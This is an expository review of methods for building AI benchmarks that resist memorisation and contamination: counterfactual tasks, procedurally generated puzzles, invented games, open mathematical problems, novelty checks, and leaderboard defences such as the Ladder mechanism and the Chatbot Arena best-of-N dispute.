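The Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw". The procedure is the same for every shift, but web pages use a shift of 3 far more often than the others. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) therefore varied the shift and compared English words with nonsense words. A model that did equally well across all shifts and both kinds of word could not be relying on familiar encodings.

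In December 2024, GPT-4o did much better on the familiar cases. Each percentage comes from 25 texts.

| Task | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode into English | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decode into nonsense | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encode English | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encode nonsense | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Memorisation is not needed to explain the decoding results, because a model can correct slips by guessing which English word fits. It cannot do this when encoding, where the output is always gibberish. GPT-4o's score of 64% on encoding English words at shift 3 therefore suggests that it had memorised how common words look in that cipher. When Musawi and Lu also asked for a table of letter substitutions, GPT-4o nearly always produced a correct one, but it still got most of the texts wrong at shifts 6 and 9.

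The benchmark is described as contamination resistant because anyone can generate unlimited new texts, so memorizing old ones helps little. It protects much less against training on similar examples, because there are only 25 different shifts and a developer could generate examples for all of them.

A larger change is to replace a rule that nearly always holds. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) expresses such counterfactual tasks with a function:

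y = f_w(x)

Here x is the question, w is the set of rules assumed to hold, f is the task and y is the right answer. A counterfactual task keeps f and x but changes w. For example, the phone problem can keep the same wording and calculation but use base 9 instead of base 10. If the model still answers correctly, it isn't applying a memorized procedure that works only under the usual rules.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) evaluates models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks of this kind. The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, whether or not they reasoned step by step, although separate checks suggested that GPT-4 usually interpreted the new rule correctly. In most cases the models still did better than chance, so they seem to have had some general ability, plus an extra advantage under the usual rules. People would probably show a similar advantage, since few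 can do arithmetic as quickly in base 9 as in base 10.

### Altered laws of physics

A model asked to work out a law of physics from experiments may instead recognise the situation and recite the textbook law. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam et al., 2025) prevents this by altering the law while keeping the physical setting. For example, Newton's law of gravitation is F = G·m₁·m₂ / r². Changing the exponent from 2 to 3, and the units of G to match, makes gravity weaken faster with distance. A model can't get the right answer by reciting the textbook formula, though general knowledge of physics still helps.

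The researchers made 108 altered laws from 12 real ones in different areas of physics. They placed each in three settings, which gave 324 tasks. In the first setting, the model studies the law alone. In the other two, the law is part of a simple or a complex system, and the model receives the system's other equations. The model chooses the inputs of a simulated experiment, sees the outputs and eventually proposes a formula. It succeeds if the formula has the right mathematical form, whatever the values of the constants.

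GPT-5 solved 75.9% of the tasks overall and GPT-4.1 solved 5.8%. The table shows GPT-5's results by setting and by the number of alterations to the law.

| Setting | 1–2 alterations | 2–4 alterations | 3–6 alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 90.3% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Simple system | 92.4% | 81.9% | 64.6% |
| Complex system | 72.9% | 63.2% | 40.3% |

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that further alterations make a law more complicated as well as less familiar, but their design helps to interpret the results because it also varies the system in which the law appears. When GPT-5 could study the law alone, extra alterations lowered its score by less than 3 points. In the complex system, the same alterations lowered it by more than 32 points. GPT-5 could therefore handle unfamiliar laws on their own, but had much more trouble when it also had to separate a law's effects from those of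 other equations. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so later models may do better.

### Rare programming languages

EsoLang-Bench, the benchmark of 80 problems in five awkward programming languages, changes only the language and keeps each problem and the six tests a program must pass. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands that act on a row of memory cells. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, and Unlambda has no variables. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. A model could not pass these tests by recalling published Python solutions.

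Sharma and Chopra gave the models full documentation for each language. GPT-5.4 got the top score, 11.2% in Befunge-98, after seeing the errors from its earlier attempts and revising its programs. It solved 9 problems, all from the easiest group of 20. No model solved a problem outside that group in any of the languages.

Adding three worked examples to the documentation raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. Examples helped more in an earlier test with different languages, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, where they raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra say this is because Pyth resembles Python, so the models could reuse what they knew.

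The researchers argue that developers have little reason to train models on programming languages such as Brainfuck and Shakespeare. As evidence, they counted GitHub projects in May 2026 and found 684,596 labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. It is plausible that no company had deliberately trained a model to write Shakespeare programs before the benchmark appeared.

The argument is weaker for the broader skill of learning an unfamiliar programming language, which would be useful to any company that uses its own language or a very new one. Shen, Cheng and colleagues are already working on ways for models to learn such languages at the time of use (*Bridging the Knowledge Void*, 2026). A developer who trained models in this skill could raise their scores on EsoLang-Bench without training them on Brainfuck, but doing so would also improve the ability the benchmark should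 measure.

Coding agents soon scored higher. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), published that June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six agents on four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run programs and test their work before submitting it. The best agent scored 88.4 percentage points higher than the worst, so it must have solved at least 88% of the problems.

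The strongest agents often wrote programs in a familiar language to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, rather than writing the rare language by hand, and then tested the result. Experiments that disallowed this technique, called metaprogramming, showed that the agents' success in those two languages depended on it. Written advice about the strategy did little to help other agents. Working helper code improved the middle-ranking agents but not the weakest.

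The earlier scores therefore measured models in a harness without such tools. The strongest agents have shown that they can deliver a working program in an unfamiliar language. This is weaker evidence that they can reason in Brainfuck itself, because they turned much of the task into a familiar one. Agents do this in ordinary languages too. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, which compares Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, reports that agents sidestepped unfamiliar languages by writing a prototype in Python first.

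### Less familiar or merely harder?

The main objection to all these designs is that a variant may be harder as well as less familiar, in which case a lower score is not evidence of memorisation. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores rose when they removed a clause that added a step to the problem, and fell when they added one or two such clauses. Difficulty alone could explain this, since a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will solve 92% of four-step problems but only 85% of eight-step ones.

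The objection is especially strong for EsoLang-Bench, since even adding two numbers in Brainfuck means moving a value between memory cells one unit at a time. Sharma and Chopra reply that models have solved olympiad problems and open problems in mathematics, so difficulty alone should not explain their low scores. But writing a proof and writing a Brainfuck program are difficult in different ways, so a model that can do the first may still fail at the second.

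Their data also give only mixed support for rarity as an explanation. Befunge-98 had fewer GitHub projects than Whitespace (86 against 125), yet the models' best score was 11.2% in Befunge-98 and zero in Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra accept that they have not proved the cause. They suggest a controlled experiment with a small artificial language, as complex as the real one, in which researchers vary how much of it a model sees in training.

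Human baselines can also help. One of the researchers wrote solutions to most of the EsoLang-Bench problems using the same documentation as the models, which shows that the problems are solvable but not how hard they are for people in general. A designer could instead give people both the original and the variant, and compare their drop in score with the model's. But people have also practised the original more, so a drop in their scores when working in base 9, for example, would partly reflect lack of practice and not just difficulty.

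### Controlling the training data

Researchers can separate familiarity from difficulty more directly by choosing what the model trains on. Sun and colleagues used the mathematics benchmark OMEGA to test a small model before and after extra training on about 1,000 problems. Programs generate the problems from 40 templates in six areas of mathematics, so the researchers know exactly what the extra training covered.

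| Generalisation | Extra training | Test | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Easier problems of one type | Harder problems of that type | Gain of 19 points, against 38 on familiar problems |
| Compositional | Two skills, separately | Problems that need both | Gain of less than 6 points |
| Transformative | Problems that suit a standard method | Similar problems that need another method | Little or no gain, often a score of 0% |

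Sun and colleagues report the exploratory gains as averages. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% on familiar levels and reached 83% on harder ones. Success on these tests rules out the possibility that the extra training included the harder level, the combination of skills or the new method.

A counting problem shows what a new method involves. In training, the model has to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by treating each possible number of c's as a separate case. In the test problem, it has to count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. Listing cases becomes laborious as n grows, and it is much quicker to subtract the words that can't be made from the total. With unlimited letters there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter n times use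 too many copies, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

The design also helps check whether difficulty, and not only unfamiliarity, explains a model's failures. On problems about greatest common divisors, Sun and colleagues trained one version of the model on levels 1 and 2 and another on levels 1 to 4. Both scored 3% on level 5, the same as before training. Practice closer to the test level did not help, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training on level 5 itself would be a stronger check, because success would show that the model could learn to solve such problems.

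Testing a model both before and after training can also reveal harm. On problems about the rank of a matrix, a measure of how many of its rows are independent, training raised accuracy by 56 percentage points on the familiar kind but lowered it from 70% to 40% on the transformative kind. Training had apparently strengthened the standard method at the expense of one that worked better on the transformative problems. The initial 70% also shows a limit of the design, because the researchers controlled only the last stage of training and the model already had some way of solving these supposedly new problems when they received it.

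## How are wholly new problems invented and checked for novelty?

Designers can get further from the training data by inventing problems from scratch than by altering known ones, because an altered problem keeps most of the original. But a new problem doesn't come with a trusted answer or a rough idea of its difficulty. Designers also have to check that it really is new, because they can reproduce something familiar without noticing.

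### Puzzles from a generator

Procedural generation uses a program to produce test items, so a designer can make new ones at will. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses it for 44 types of task, from summing lists of numbers to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. For each type, a generator takes a random seed and settings such as the length of the list, and returns a problem.

The program also has to find every right answer. For arithmetic, it computes the result. For constraint puzzles, the researchers use solvers, which search the possibilities systematically and either confirm that there is exactly one solution or list all the solutions. A model gets credit for any solution on the list. For example, there are two ways to place four queens on a 4 × 4 chessboard so that none attacks another, and a test that stored only one of them would reject some correct answers. If a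 problem has no solution, the program discards it, which avoids accidentally impossible tasks like those in the Hugging Face incident.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that memorised answers are of almost no use because there are so many possible problems. Suppose a task has N equally likely instances and the training data contain C of them. Then:

chance that a fresh instance is in the training data ≤ C / N

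They take N to be above 10¹⁵ and C to be below 10¹², so the chance is under 1 in 1,000. They state that N is this large for every task, but for N-Queens (the queens puzzle on larger boards) and Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle), their examples only put it above 10¹². With N = 10¹², the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. The real risk is still small, since no training set is likely to contain a trillion N-Queens puzzles.

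A more serious limit is that the instances are new but the types of problem are old, as with the Caesar cipher texts. Srivastava and colleagues accept this and claim only that their benchmark resists memorisation of exact instances. It can therefore show whether a model can carry out a known procedure, but not whether the model could find one for an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### Games written by a language model

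Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had a language model invent the rules as well. Their benchmark, gg-bench, consists of two-player games, which they made in four stages:

1. OpenAI's o1 model wrote 1,000 rulebooks for turn-based games.
2. It turned each rulebook into a program that runs the game and lists the legal moves, and wrote a description of what each move does.
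3. The researchers trained an opponent for each game by reinforcement learning. The opponent practised against earlier versions of itself for a million steps. During the test, it simulates 100 continuations before each move.
4. Automatic filters removed games that crashed, went on for more than 100 moves or had an opponent that might be unbeatable.

In one of the games, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming whole numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its own value to the player's total. A composite number does the same, but also adds the sum of its factors to the opponent's total.

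A model succeeds by beating the trained opponent, so no answer key is needed. To show that each opponent could be beaten, the researchers saved four versions of it during training and made them play one another. They kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time, and they used the losing version in the benchmark. Only 126 of the 1,000 games passed all the filters.

The models tested received the rules, the board state and the legal moves. GPT-4o won 9% of its games and o1 won 36%. Both models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

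The filters also changed the mix of games. Number games rose from 20% of the set to 37%, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because their winning conditions are harder to program. The researchers then checked 10 of the 126 games by hand and found that the code followed the rules in all of them, but a sample this small can't rule out errors in up to about a quarter of the games.

### Worlds with hidden rules

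A model playing gg-bench reads the rules before its first move. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, want tests in which players have to discover at least some of the rules for themselves. They set out three requirements for such games:

- **New structure:** the rules, objects or goals should be unfamiliar, and some should be hidden or change during play. New levels of a familiar game are not enough.
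- **Easy for people to learn:** this allows a comparison with human players and discourages arbitrary rules.
- **Variety:** a set of games should call for different kinds of knowledge, such as how objects move or what other players intend. It should also offer different ways to learn, such as exploration, instructions and demonstrations.

The first two requirements are in tension because people learn a game quickly when it fits what they already know about objects and goals, and a language model may have picked up much of the same knowledge from text. Ying and colleagues also note that games become less novel as players gain experience, so they propose making a benchmark a process that keeps producing games. They leave open whether success in games carries over to the real world.

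*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of hidden rules to the motion of particles. It has 22 simulated worlds, 11 of them public. NewtonBench, the earlier benchmark of altered physical laws, gives the model the relevant quantities, but in DiscoverPhysics the model may have to work out that an invisible particle exists or that the force changes with time.

The "oscillator" world shows how a session works. A fixed particle pulls on a moving one, then pushes it away, then pulls again, because the strength of the force varies with time t:

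G(t) = G₀ cos(ωt + φ)

The model is not given this information. In each round it designs an experiment by choosing the moving particle's starting position and speed, a property of each particle, and when to measure. The simulator calculates the motion and returns the measurements with a little random error. The model can also propose a formula and use a tool to find the constants that best fit the data. It has up to 16 rounds but can stop earlier.

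Wiemann and colleagues describe two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 that differed only in the random seed:

| Round | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tries a range of positions and times, and notices that the velocity oscillates | Tries a range of positions and times, and guesses that the force is proportional to 1/r |
| 2 | Measures over much longer times | Measures over very short times |
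| 3 | Concludes that the force changes with time and asks for a fit | Asks for a fit, but the tool returns an error |
| 4 | Checks the fit and submits its law | Measures over even shorter times |
| 5 | | Submits the 1/r law |

In the failed run, the model chose experiments that could not have shown that its first guess was wrong.

At the end, the model submits a short written explanation and a Python function that predicts the motion. The researchers run the function on particles whose paths the model has not seen. The model passes only if the function's squared error is less than 10% of the variance of those paths and another language model, using a marking guide written by experts, gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10.

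An example from another world shows why both scores are useful. Qwen3.5 submitted an ordinary inverse-square law, and its predictions were almost perfect. But its explanation scored only 5 out of 10, because the true force weakens more slowly with distance. The formula worked for the test particles but would fail at greater distances.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% on at least one of five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed only 36% in five attempts. Both had the most trouble with worlds that contained hidden structure, such as dark matter or an extra dimension.

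Wiemann and colleagues call their worlds "curated rather than genuinely novel". Many of them borrow from real physics, including dark matter, the expansion of the universe and the Yukawa force, which fades quickly with distance. A model that knows physics therefore already has ideas to try, so the benchmark mainly tests whether it can design experiments to choose between them.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a similar test by ARIA, a British research funding agency. The test has five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules. GPT-5.5 found all the rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. The scoring is generous because it uses the best of three runs and does not penalise wrong rules, so a model can gain by proposing many rules.

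### Open research problems

An open problem is one that nobody is known to have solved, so there is no complete solution for a model to memorise. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In July, Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. These results show that models can produce new mathematics, but not how often they succeed, because the companies have not said how many other problems their models failed to solve.

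*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 open conjectures, fixed in advance. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from a collection of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra raised its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

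Other open problems are much easier. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, and Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them for at most $50 each. For 47% of the conjectures, the sequence's encyclopedia entry lists no links or references, so few people may have tried to prove them. A problem can also be open only because it is recent. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of mathematics papers that used AI, counts 717 open problems, 36 of which date from 2026.

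#### Grading without an answer key

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For instance, a program can check whether a proposed formula gives the right number to many decimal places. Adamczewski and Bloom object that such agreement is strong evidence but not proof. They add that most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which this method cannot check.

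Their own benchmark requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A model may prove or disprove each conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a usable item. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's results on the sequence conjectures with a second program, which rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had a defect. The second program also accepted two proofs that the first had run out of resources to check, so the total fell only from 147 to 144. Requiring Lean can also understate a model's ability, because a model may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean.

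In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by having language models grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Their 82 problems come from mathematics and theoretical physics, and four models judged every solution separately. GPT-6 Astra solved between 9 and 15, depending on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted seven of its own solutions and no more than three from any other company's model, although the other judges accepted between five and seven from several of those models. GPT-5.6 Sol may have favoured OpenAI's models, or it may have noticed errors that the other judges missed. The scores can't be used to tell which, because the problems have no known answers.

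An alternative is to use human experts. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the First Proof project, which uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so the organisers know that each one is solvable. In its second round, thirty referees assessed 39 submissions for novelty and clarity as well as correctness. These assessments are more informative than a pass or fail mark, but the organisers need to find referees again for every new system.

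#### New results from known methods

A model can solve an open problem without having a new idea. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved earlier were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He picked the 68 conjectures partly to avoid this, but he and Adamczewski warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method.

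The mathematician Terence Tao describes a spectrum of how new a model's solution is. At one end, the solution is already in the literature and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the model combines known results in a way that would count as real research if a person did it. A proof checker cannot place a solution on this spectrum, so an expert has to read it. For example, GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture about colouring infinite graphs in all six of its attempts. After a first reading, Bloom and Adamczewski think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. The one they summarise is elementary, but nobody is known to have found it before.

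Open problems may also be solved at any time, and once a solution is public, the problem is no better protected than any other published item. Other mathematicians published solutions to two of the benchmark problems in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) while the paper was being written.

### How can a designer check novelty?

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on ARC Prize's benchmark of interactive games, describes a compression test. The designers asked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. If so, they considered the games too alike. In symbols, where L is the length of a program, two games A and B fail if:

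L(joint) ≤ ½ · (L(A) + L(B))

Suppose the separate programs for two games have 400 and 500 lines, 900 in total. The games fail the novelty check if a joint program needs 450 lines or fewer. If the two solutions share 300 lines, a joint program needs about 600, so the games pass even though most of the first solution also works for the second.

The threshold is lenient, so the test is suited to finding near-duplicates. A joint program of 450 lines also solves the second game by itself, so the 500-line program was longer than necessary. If both separate programs were as short as possible, the joint one could never be shorter than the longer of the two, and only games with practically the same solution could fail. Real programs are rarely that short, so the result depends partly on how concisely somebody wrote them. A designer who wants more variety could reject pairs whose joint program is,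 say, at least 25% shorter than the two separate programs combined, which here means 675 lines or fewer.

A simpler check is to compare the text or code of the items. Verma and colleagues ran the gg-bench games through Dolos, a code plagiarism detector. They took each game's highest similarity to any other game, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.41, compared with 0.72 for sample collections of plagiarised programs. The 0.41 figure overstates the resemblance, because every game needs some of the same standard code.

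Comparing the text of gg-bench's games with one another also cannot reveal whether one of them duplicates a game from outside the benchmark. In the gg-bench game Isolation, players take turns claiming squares in a row of 13, never next to a square already claimed, and the last player able to move wins. Mathematicians know this as a form of Dawson's chess and worked out long ago how to play it perfectly.

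A third approach uses a language model's probabilities, on the assumption that unfamiliar text will get lower ones. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to sort existing datasets by likelihood. They trained other models on the likely examples and tested them on the unlikely ones. On a task of turning questions into database queries, one model's accuracy was 78.6% with a random split and 66.0% with the likelihood split.

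Length explained part of that drop, since every extra word makes a text less probable. When Godbole and Jia compared only examples of similar length, accuracy recovered to 71.3%. They caution that none of their examples were truly out-of-distribution, because all came from the same original datasets. Likelihood measures how unusual the wording is, which can differ from how unusual the problem is.

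The table applies the three checks to some made-up cases.

| Item | Text overlap | Model likelihood | Compression test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses, retold as farmers claiming fields | Probably misses the copy | Probably rates it as fairly familiar | Catches it, if the designer compares it with noughts and crosses |
| Noughts and crosses, described in invented words | Misses the copy | Wrongly rates it as new | Catches it, on the same condition |
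| A new game in plain English and standard code | May wrongly flag it | May wrongly rate it as familiar | Passes it |

The compression test works best here because it compares solutions instead of descriptions. It also takes the most work, since someone has to write a program that solves each game, and it can only detect similarities to games the designer thought to include.

### Do models find invented games harder?

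Another way to look for an effect of novelty is to have models play both familiar and invented games. In an informal pilot in 2025, a blogger used chess, Go on a small board, Connect 4 and three invented games of roughly the same complexity. The players were four OpenAI models, a program that moved at random and a group of the blogger's friends and relatives. Each player faced every other once at each game, for a total of 90 matches.

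The blogger expected the models to do worse at the invented games, but they did not. With one point for a win and half for a draw, the results were:

| Player | Classic games (out of 15) | Invented games (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.5 | 2 |
| Random moves | 3 | 5 |
| People | 14 | 9.5 |

This is weak evidence that novelty makes no difference. Each player had only five matches at each game, so chance could have affected the results a lot, and most of the human decline came from a single invented game. The scores are also relative, so the totals would have looked the same if every player had been equally bad at the invented games.

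The models may also have had little useful knowledge of chess, and novelty can lower a score only if the player has such knowledge of the familiar version. GPT-5 opened its chess games sensibly, but in one game it tried for hours to complete a checkmate with a queen and a knight and never managed it. The people were beginners too, and had no chance to improve by playing the same opponent again. The pilot is a reminder that a designer cannot assume an invented game is harder for a model than a famous one.

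### When a model writes the test

Using a language model to invent items takes little effort, but the model may draw on what it and similar models already know. This happened when Verma and colleagues repeated their procedure with GPT-4o in place of o1. Only 10 of its 1,000 games passed the filters, and 8 of those were nearly identical versions of noughts and crosses. The researchers take o1's greater variety as a sign that stronger models will write better games. They may be right, but a game can look original and still be an old one, as Isolation shows.

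*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports the same tendency in models that wrote passages for a translation test. Each model's passages resembled one another more than they resembled other models' passages, even when the topics were different.

Such habits can also give an advantage to the model that writes a test. *Silencer* (2025) compares models on tests of mathematics and language understanding that the models wrote. After allowing for differences in difficulty, models generally did better on their own tests, by an average of 0.103 on one type of task and 0.058 on the other. In gg-bench, o1 wrote the games and also got the highest score, but its lead over DeepSeek-R1 was less than 4 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

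ARIA raises the broader worry that environments that models help to create may be "rigged in the models' favour". Designers can detect a bias towards one model by having several models write items and testing every model on every set. This would not expose a bias that the models share. Models that learned from much the same text may all favour the same ideas, which would make each other's games easy for them. To detect a shared bias, designers would need to include games invented by people and compare how hard models and human players find them.

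## How do secrecy, renewal and submission limits protect a test?

A new test item stops being unfamiliar once a model or its developers have seen it. Publishing a benchmark exposes its items, because other websites copy them and later models train on the copies. Testing a commercial model also exposes the items, because the tester has to send every question to the company's computers. Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, an American university entrance exam, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Pupils remember little of an exam they have sat, but an AI company can keep every question it receives.

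Hiding the items completely would still not be enough, because each score reveals a little about the answers.

### How scores reveal hidden answers

Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions, and anyone may submit a list of answers and see what share of them is right. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a way to score well without reading the questions:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
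2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept lists give.

With 100 questions, the score of a random list has a standard deviation of 5 points. The lists in the upper half beat 50% by about 4 points on average, so each has about a 54% chance of being right on any one question. That is little help by itself. But 100 submissions leave about 50 such lists, and a majority vote among them is right about 71% of the time. In general:

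expected score ≈ Φ(√(k / (π·n)))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Random submissions | Score on 100 questions | Score on 4,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 51% |
| 100 | 71% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 61% |

The combined list would score 50% on new questions in every case. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a test with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The combined list did much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better on the other 8,000.

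Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, splits its tests in this way and uses the second part for the final ranking. The split protects that ranking but not the public scores. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit and rounds the scores. Rounding to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, does not hinder the attack. The rounding would have to be coarser than about 1/√n to interfere with it, where n is the number of questions. For 4,000 questions, that is 1.6 percentage points.

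When language model developers try many small changes and keep those that raise the score, the effect is similar to submitting random answers and keeping the ones that score well. Some of the changes will have helped only by luck, and together these make the score overstate the model's ability.

### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only if it clearly beats the participant's previous best. They state the rule for error rates, where lower is better. If e is the error rate of submission t on the hidden items, R is the figure the participant sees and η is a fixed margin, then:

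- if eₜ < Rₜ₋₁ − η, then Rₜ = eₜ, rounded to the nearest multiple of η
- otherwise, Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁

With a margin of 1 point, a series of submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual error rate | What the participant sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.4% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 29% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 29% |

The participant can't tell whether submission 4 was slightly or much worse than submission 3, so there is far less information to combine. The displayed figure can also improve only about 1/η times in the whole competition. This keeps the number of possible feedback histories small, which is what makes it possible to prove an error bound. With a suitable margin, it is very likely that the displayed figure always stays within

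C · (log(k·n) / n)^(1/3)

of the lowest true error rate among the submissions so far, where C is a constant. Going from 10 to 1,000 submissions on a 4,000-item test raises this bound by only 13%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the random-list attack becomes about ten times as effective. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of (log k / n)^(1/2).

The bound is loose for tests of a realistic size. Even if C were 1, it would be about 16 percentage points for 1,000 submissions and 4,000 items. The experiments are more encouraging. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets the margin automatically, requiring each improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference. Under attack, its error was no larger than chance would produce among that many random lists. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly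 changed. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the second result shows only that the Ladder does little harm under those conditions.

The guarantee depends on participants not opening extra accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The Ladder also suits competitions better than benchmarks, because a competition needs only each team's best result, while people comparing language models want a score for every model.

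### Publishing the best of many versions

Even without learning anything about the answers, a company can benefit from repeated scoring by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. This practice led to a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

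Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had privately tested several unreleased versions of their models without having to publish all the scores. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

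The expected benefit is easy to calculate if the versions are equally good. Suppose N versions all have a true rating of μ, and each measured rating has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Then:

expected highest rating = μ + σ·e_N

Here e_N is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. An experiment by Singh and colleagues provides an estimate of σ. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names, and it got ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, σ is about 10.7.

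| Versions tested | e_N | Expected gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 21 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24 |

Small gains can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Four other models ranked between the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, answers in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two ratings had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was only noise. This is true, but a company still benefits if it can publish the higher of two noisy ratings.

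The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report their simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, 11 points corresponds to a σ of about 5, which is plausible for ratings based on that many votes, so LMArena's estimate is more credible for versions of equal ability.

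Larger gains are possible when the versions really differ, but then part of the gain is genuine. If the true ratings vary with standard deviation τ and measurement error has standard deviation σ, the real share of the winner's expected lead is τ² / (τ² + σ²). When τ and σ are equal, luck accounts for half the winner's expected lead. LMArena thinks it is good that the leaderboard helps companies find their best model.

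New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on a chosen model's rating. If half of the model's votes date from before the company chose it, about half of that effect remains. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark ratings as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Calculating the published rating only from votes cast after the choice would be cleaner. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every rating and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. LMArena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

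Private testing also gives companies more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could differ. The experiment still suggests that companies can prepare for a constant supply of new prompts by training on earlier ones, because the next month's prompts will resemble the last month's.

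The formula for the best of N versions also applies to ordinary benchmarks. If a model has an independent 50% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly, its score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so publishing the best of 10 equally able versions would add about 7.7 points on average. With 1,000 items, the gain would be about 2.4 points. The gain is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same items, as versions of one model often do.

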